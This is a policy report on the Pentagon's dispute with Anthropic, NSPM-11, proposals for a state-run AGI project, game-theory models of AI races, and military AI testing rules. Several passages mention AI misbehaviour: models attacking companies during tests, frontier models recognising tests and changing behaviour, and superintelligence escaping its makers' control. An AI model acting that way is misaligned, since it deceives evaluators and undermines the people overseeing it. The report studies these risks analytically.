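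The Pentagon got its terms mainly because several companies could supply what it needed. It made an exception when no rival product would do, as with the NSA's use of Mythos. The dispute also suggests that fear of China does not fully explain American policy. Pentagon leaders cared enough about control to spend seven months replacing a model that worked. If speed had been their only concern, they would have kept their best-established supplier and accepted two limits on uses they said they had no plans for.

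### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. One, a section of the military code (10 U.S.C. 3252), concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 Act.

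On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the military code. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcements. He had warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government produced no evidence of them and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, which officials blamed partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin also thought it inconsistent that the government had threatened Anthropic with a law for essential suppliers and then, three days later, called it a danger.

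The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever, so it could reasonably fear that a later one would refuse work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the Act doesn't require a bad motive. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

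Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the Act was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's warning is credible because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google as easily as to Anthropic. A company that finds its model unsafe for some military task now has a reason to keep quiet about it, or to present the limit as advice instead of a condition. This is one of the clearer ways the dispute could weaken safety work, though nobody has yet shown that a supplier has done either for this reason.

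The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. It does not stop the rest of the government from using Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. The Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but its statement did not mention the NSA's tests of Mythos.

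Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will grant it, because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### NSPM-11's clauses on suppliers

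Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy on 5 June, while both lawsuits were under way. In one clause of NSPM-11, he told national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, and that no one can make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. They are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

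Another clause requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can do so for default, if the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year at a time, for example to test a model or meet an urgent operational need, but must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

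Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the clauses came from the Anthropic dispute (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). He said that if the administration lost in court, it could use them to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thought that unlikely. She thought the clauses reflected a broader concern about depending on single suppliers, and pointed out that the policy will have little effect until officials write it into individual contracts.

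The ban on disabling systems, read literally, would not have applied to Anthropic. According to the evidence Lin accepted, the company couldn't disable Claude once the Pentagon had it, and its two limits were only written terms. The ban is better suited to cases where a company runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer. A government has good reason to guard against that in wartime. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in such a model would need official approval before making a major repair, and could not withdraw the model on its own.

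### Ownership stakes and emergency powers

A government that owns part of a company can influence it without giving it orders. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants and other payments promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent, but took no seat on the board. A month earlier the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in magnets for drones and missiles. These investments support American production of supplies the armed forces need, but they don't give the Pentagon access to any AI model.

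Ten per cent of a leading AI company would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than Congress is likely to provide. China has shown that a much smaller holding can give a state influence over a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which gave it the right to appoint a director. Such "golden shares" work because the state already has other ways to put pressure on the company. Any government that owns part of an AI supplier also has a conflict of interest, because it would lose money by enforcing a safety rule that delayed the company's products.

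The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Kendall considered Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic unusual but consistent with the law. In late February Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so he thought the government could reasonably insist on having Claude until a rival's product was ready.

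Forcing Anthropic to drop two contract terms would have been fairly simple, since the terms had no technical effect. If Claude's training had made it refuse a task, the government would have needed to make Anthropic's engineers build a different model, and it is much less certain that the Act allows that. Even a successful order would have secured only the existing version, which would soon have fallen behind if the engineers resigned or otherwise stopped improving it.

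### The case for a state-run project

Some people think the government should stop depending on suppliers' consent and take charge of the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. The comparison is misleading, because the commission did not propose a government laboratory like the one that built the atomic bomb.

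Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies serving it roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin serve the Pentagon. He thought that no start-up could stop Chinese spies from stealing a model powerful enough to decide a war, and he preferred that such a model be controlled by a chain of command that answers to voters rather than by a chief executive. He also argued that if China couldn't steal the model, the United States could spend part of its lead making it safe, which several companies racing each other could not do.

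### The case against it

Cost is the most immediate obstacle to merging the companies' work into a single government project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. American AI companies attracted that much private investment every five or six weeks in 2025. Congress has not funded even the Pentagon's computing plan and is unlikely to outspend the companies, so the government would have to take over their machines and staff. Many of the engineers are foreigners who could not get a security clearance. A single project would also end the competition that let the Pentagon replace Claude within months.

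Secrecy might protect a model from theft, though it didn't keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. It would also hide failures. Outsiders know that Anthropic's models attacked real companies during tests because Anthropic published the details, and how well OpenAI's models break into networks because AISI tested them. A secret project would need inspectors with full access and enough independence to stop the work. Aschenbrenner's plan depends heavily on officials choosing to slow down when nobody outside the project can see the danger.

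A state project would also concentrate power. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers. Staff of a government project could resign but could not withhold the model. Aschenbrenner relies on the courts and Congress to restrain a president. In the Anthropic case, the courts took about six months to rule on orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media, and their rulings differed. Judges would find it far harder to review secret orders about a secret system.

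Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the United States tried to gain a permanent advantage, China would probably respond with its own project or with sabotage. Schmidt made this objection although he had called for much more government spending on AI in 2021. A related argument, the "Manhattan Trap", is that the assumptions used to justify such a race also make it extremely dangerous.

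Aschenbrenner's point about theft is the strongest part of the case for a state project, but preventing theft doesn't require one. Agencies can help companies guard their models, as Trump ordered in NSPM-11. If that fails to keep Chinese spies out, the case for direct control will be stronger.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. He compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models on one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for specific scientific fields and to let AI agents plan and run experiments. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

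In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic, to work on the Genesis Mission. The mission therefore depends on the companies that a state-run project would replace, and it gives the government no control over them. Its purpose is to apply AI to physics, energy and materials, not to build AGI. Trump's order creating the mission could not fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money.

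The mission also has a military side, because the department designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump told the energy secretary to use the mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security. That instruction is one sentence long and has no deadline or budget, while most of the instructions around it set a limit of 90 or 120 days. The department is no better protected from disputes with suppliers than the Pentagon. Within days of Trump's order of 27 February, the department's nuclear security agency had told Anthropic to stop work.

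## Why racing can reduce safety work: the formal models

A government or company that stops to test its AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much safety competitors would give up to keep up. These models describe how carefully rivals build arms, whereas Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how much rivals spend on them. Nobody has fitted the game-theory models to real data, so their numbers are not forecasts, but they can show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race and which let competitors escape one.

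### A race that rewards cutting corners

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety a team adds reduces its speed by one unit. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

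A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the team's loss from the rival's win. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then also its chance of success. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if:

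s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. It therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1, the result Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 if e is 1, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The leader would be completely safe if it had no rival, so in both examples it gives up most of its safety because of a team that loses anyway. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

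The formula supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could use part of a lead over China for safety work. In the model, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety. But an effort to get ahead may also make the rivals more hostile. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while hostility (e) rose from 0.5 to 1, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

The leader in the model also spends as much of its lead on safety as it can, which a real government might not do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) raise this objection to Aschenbrenner's plan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) would do what its makers intended.

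### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams knew. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the safer the race is. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
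|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

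The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing expects cutting safety to raise its chance of winning only slightly, and must weigh that gain against the added risk. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

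*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can reduce competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, since the smallest lead guarantees victory.

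Armstrong's model does not justify secrecy between governments, because even the ignorant teams in it know the true range of possible capabilities. A government that assumes the worst about a secretive rival behaves as if the rival were close behind, which is the most dangerous case.

### Why safety might fall to a minimum

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, rivalry pushes safety even lower. A state's security, U, is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

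U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, measures how much a rival's strength harms a state. Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment, which means making an AI follow human intentions, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses to improve alignment loses security if its rival carries on. Each state therefore cuts alignment to the lowest workable level, below what would be best for the world.

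Suppose ψ is 1, and a state reaches a capability of 10 with minimal alignment work or 8 with careful alignment work. If both states are careful, each has a security of 8 − 8, or 0. If only one cuts alignment work to the minimum, its security rises to 2 and its rival's falls to −2. If both do, each has a security of 0 again, but their AI is more dangerous.

But the result does not depend on rivalry. If ψ were 0, a state would still prefer 10 to 8 and would still cut alignment to the minimum, because the formula contains no cost for a disaster. Catalini and colleagues justify leaving it out by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a more distant one. The model assumes, rather than proves, that officials have these priorities, though some may well think that way.

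Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, does include the cost of disaster and finds that it still fails to deter. Two states are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy AGI. An example using Tan's formulas shows why. Suppose deployment costs 8, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of working safely, the first state to deploy wins the whole prize, V, and a disaster would cost each state 100. The expected loss from disaster is then 20, and the two payoffs are:

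Deploying first: 0.8V − 20 − 8

Letting the rival deploy first: −20

The expected disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so a state prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 10. But going first is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds 35. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody did. If the loss from a disaster were 200, the region would stretch from 10 to 60. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without discouraging the race.

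A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Preventing the rival from going first is then worth 10 to it, more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The people who most fear disaster and most distrust their competitors therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

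Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If both could wait, restraint would be worth 0 instead of −20, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan thinks the assumption is right once a race is under way, and proposes reducing the winner's gain. In the example, the suicide region would disappear if the second state received about 42 per cent of the prize. Making a state that deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage would also help, although it is unclear who could force a great power to pay.

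### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It accepts two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

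If both assumptions are true, China would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand the stakes, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Spies might also steal the model, which would make an attack unnecessary but end the American lead.

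The same assumptions make a loss of control more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could also threaten its makers. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the system would probably have to appear suddenly, leaving very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it obeyed orders, the few people who commanded it would gain enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the democracy that winning was meant to protect.

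They therefore reject the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table has the last two figures the wrong way round, but their explanation makes the meaning clear.)

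Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect inspection. But the low figure comes from the large reward they chose for mutual restraint. If that reward were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be 50 per cent sure, and if it were less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

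Another of their examples shows how racing can still be rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for America. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

Whether governments race therefore depends largely on what each believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubt that the US government has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. If American officials wrongly assume that China is racing, they could start a race themselves.

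The Manhattan Trap applies to superintelligence, not to most of what armed forces are buying now. They are buying drones that find their own way to a target and software that suggests targets. Both improve gradually, and neither gives its owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman doubt that arms control could cover military AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

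### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause work on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, but anyone can check the mathematics.

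Two states each choose either to race, with a safety level s of 0.85, or to pause, with a safety level of 1. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as Armstrong's enmity. If there is a disaster, each state loses C, which can be much greater than 1. A lead or extra speed helps less when technological uncertainty, σ, is higher.

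Racing gives a state a boost, B, equal to (1 − s)/σ. Let P be the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. A state should pause when C is at least as large as these thresholds:

If the rival pauses: W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

If the rival races: sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1

If W is 1, so that the winner gets everything, and σ is 0.1, the thresholds for two equal states are about 1.6 and about 8.9. Both states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

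The thresholds change if one state is ahead. In the table, racing is worth 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead.

| Lead | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Laggard pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses if rival races | Laggard pauses if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A lead makes it easier for the leader to pause and harder for the laggard. With a lead of 0.2, if C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If C is 4, both pause, because the laggard no longer thinks the chance of winning is worth the danger.

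A smaller prize or more uncertainty also makes restraint easier. For two equal states, reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure victory.

The size of the disaster matters in this model but not in Tan's, because here a state that "pauses" can still win. It keeps competing at a slower, perfectly safe pace, and if it wins there is no disaster. If pausing meant giving up all chance of victory, a state with a racing rival would face a 15 per cent risk of disaster whether or not it raced too. C would then cancel out, as it does in Tan's model, and pausing would never be the better choice. The model therefore supports careful development more strongly than it supports the moratorium its authors want.

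Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are good evidence of public concern but weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis. President Trump's decision to shorten a safety review in June 2026 shows that a government can take a danger seriously and still worry more about losing its lead.

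*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, presents a simpler model with a similar threshold. Two countries each choose between normal development and faster development that neglects risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived danger, both are likely to speed up. If the danger seems greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

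In all these models except Root's and part of RAND's earlier work, states choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. The firms can race or they can "pace", which means holding development back to let safety catch up. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, either can be stable at intermediate levels, and only pacing is stable if the risk is high.

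Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 5 per cent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, each firm prefers that both keep pace with safety research once that risk exceeds 5 per cent a year. This preference does not require concern for the public, because the only loss the firms suffer from a disaster in the model is their own future profits. A firm might still race if it expected the other to do so.

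Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's result is the opposite, that ignorance is safest, because a team in a single contest has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close. When the contest is long, a firm that can see its rival's progress can slow down without fear of a surprise. The competition between Washington and Beijing has already lasted for years and both sides keep adjusting, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide.

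### Whether safety costs speed

Nearly all these models assume that safety slows a competitor down. Without that assumption, competitors lose most of their reason to cut safety. If capability alone decided who won Armstrong's race, every team would choose complete safety. In Roussel's model, B would be 0 and both thresholds would fall to −1, so a state would always prefer to pause. Catalini and colleagues state the assumption as a condition, writing "if alignment acts as a drag" on the growth of capability.

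The evidence offered for the assumption that safety work slows development is thin. Rendall and colleagues simply state that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. Tan mentions that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. This suggests that the company put other work first, but it doesn't show that the team had slowed development.

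How racing reduces safety work depends on the kind of work. Pre-release tests and outside reviews take time. The V-22 Osprey programme, for example, skipped many of its planned tests to save time. Safety research can also take staff and computing power away from work on capability.

Other safety work makes a system more useful, because an AI that follows instructions and behaves predictably is a better product and a better weapon. Catalini and colleagues make this point when they advise companies to treat checking AI's work as "a primary production technology" and a source of competitive advantage. That advice is hard to reconcile with their model of rival states, in which alignment is only a burden.

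Competition reduces safety much less if Armstrong's model is changed so that some safety work doesn't slow a team down. Suppose the first 0.4 of safety is work that a team would do anyway to make its AI function, and only safety beyond that level slows it down. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 1, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2 and still stay ahead, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Competition still removes much of the safety work that does slow the team down.

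Racing can also harm safety in ways that don't depend on this trade-off, so they could affect even a state that spends heavily on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that if AI develops faster, researchers have fewer years to learn how to control it. Rivals are also less willing to cooperate on safety research and more inclined to keep their work secret, so outsiders have less chance to notice a danger.

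### Whether unsafe AI is any use to armed forces

One objection to the models is that a military gains nothing by winning a race with a system that doesn't work. A drone that attacks its own side is a liability, and commanders won't rely on software that fails under jamming. *AI Arms Race*, a discussion of Armstrong's model on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar argument that development teams have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Military buyers do often give up some performance for reliability, which is a reason to doubt that competition would reduce safety to zero.

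It works best for failures that show up in tests. A fault that occurs once in every thousand uses has about a 90 per cent chance of going unseen in a hundred trials. An army that used the system thousands of times would probably encounter the fault, possibly in combat. A government under pressure may stop testing after a hundred successes and sincerely believe that the system is reliable.

Developers of advanced AI train a system by rewarding what it does, but they know much less about why it does it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a system may therefore behave very differently in situations unlike those in its training. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. More tests of the same kind would not necessarily solve this problem.

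A desperate state may accept a risk it knows about. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind usually avoids a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. It may not wait if the two are bitter enemies and it is capable enough to have a real chance. A government that expects to lose a war without an unreliable weapon has little reason to hold it back.

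The objection is weakest where other people suffer the damage. An army wants its targeting software to hit enemy positions, but has a weaker incentive to prevent errors that kill foreign civilians. An intelligence agency wants its cyber tools to get into a rival's network, but may care less if they also damage a hospital in a third country. Catalini and colleagues include this problem in their model of companies, where spending on checks depends on how much of the damage the user has to pay for. Suppose a check costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of expected damage. The check is worth doing overall, but a user who would pay for only a tenth of the damage would be spending $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it skips the check. It would do so even without a rival, and a race gives it another reason.

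## Testing and human-control rules in military programmes

Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff who oversee its weapons tests and told its AI programmes to treat moving too slowly as the greater danger. President Trump has also ordered new testing methods and more research on keeping military AI under control. Officials cited foreign rivals as a reason for some of the pressure for speed but gave other reasons for the staff cuts.

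### How the armed forces test AI

A new system first has to meet its specification. Testers might run an image-recognition program on footage it has never processed, then count the objects it misses and the objects it mislabels. Later, in operational testing, troops use the system in realistic conditions, because a weapon can meet every technical requirement and still be of little use in combat, as POGO, a group that monitors the US government, points out.

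Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services run most of the tests on their own weapons. The office oversees those tests for major programmes and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. It needs that independence because a service that has spent years on a weapon has a reason to judge it favourably.

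AI is harder to test than most equipment. A developer can replace the software every few weeks, and each version may fail in different ways, so test results for one version are only a rough guide to the next.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons also have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012. He wanted to reduce the chance that a failure would make a weapon attack an unintended target, and to limit the damage if it did. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of failure he had in mind included coding errors, lost communications, enemy cyberattacks and human mistakes.

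The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that a weapon's design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and intervene if the weapon starts to act in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI rules. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing that every weapon goes through. When the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, it created a working group to help with those reviews, DefenseScoop (2023) reported.

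The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise "appropriate" judgement by choosing where and when a weapon may attack, while software chooses the targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive also covers only weapons, so it leaves out software such as Maven that recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive has no testing procedures specific to AI.

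### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He also put its senior leaders on leave and ended its contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he explained that a review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, and he did not mention any foreign rival.

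The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts, from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
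| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cuts differ. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and other lawmakers told Hegseth in an August 2026 letter that the office had been authorised to employ 126 civilians, a figure they also took from GAO. Military Times (2025) reported that 82 civilians were working there.

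The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the loss of staff. Even so, the table's figures show that the workload rose from three programmes per civilian post to nearly four. Some staff took over programmes in fields they didn't know, and for about two months they had no access to the contractor's central store of test data. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but had also raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings.

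In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new equipment. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) repeats a concern in the GAO audit that the services may be using such routes to avoid operational testing. New drones and AI tools are obvious candidates for a fast track, so this gap probably affects them more than it affects ships. By the end of July the testing office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which weapons have problems.

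### The strategy of January 2026

In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. The sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he could have meant agreement among the Pentagon's many offices rather than AI that follows human intentions.

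Hegseth listed testing and certification alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, because Congress requires it. Directive 3000.09 is only a Pentagon policy, so the board might be able to waive it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

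He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them on military tasks. The strategy requires measurements of how fast programmes deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not of how often it fails. A classified annex might require that.

The Pentagon had few staff to apply its existing principles for responsible AI. In February 2026 the division responsible for them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of its 64 planned measures, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the Government Accountability Office they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

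GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which is part of the purpose of testing. It is more worrying that four said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. But ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

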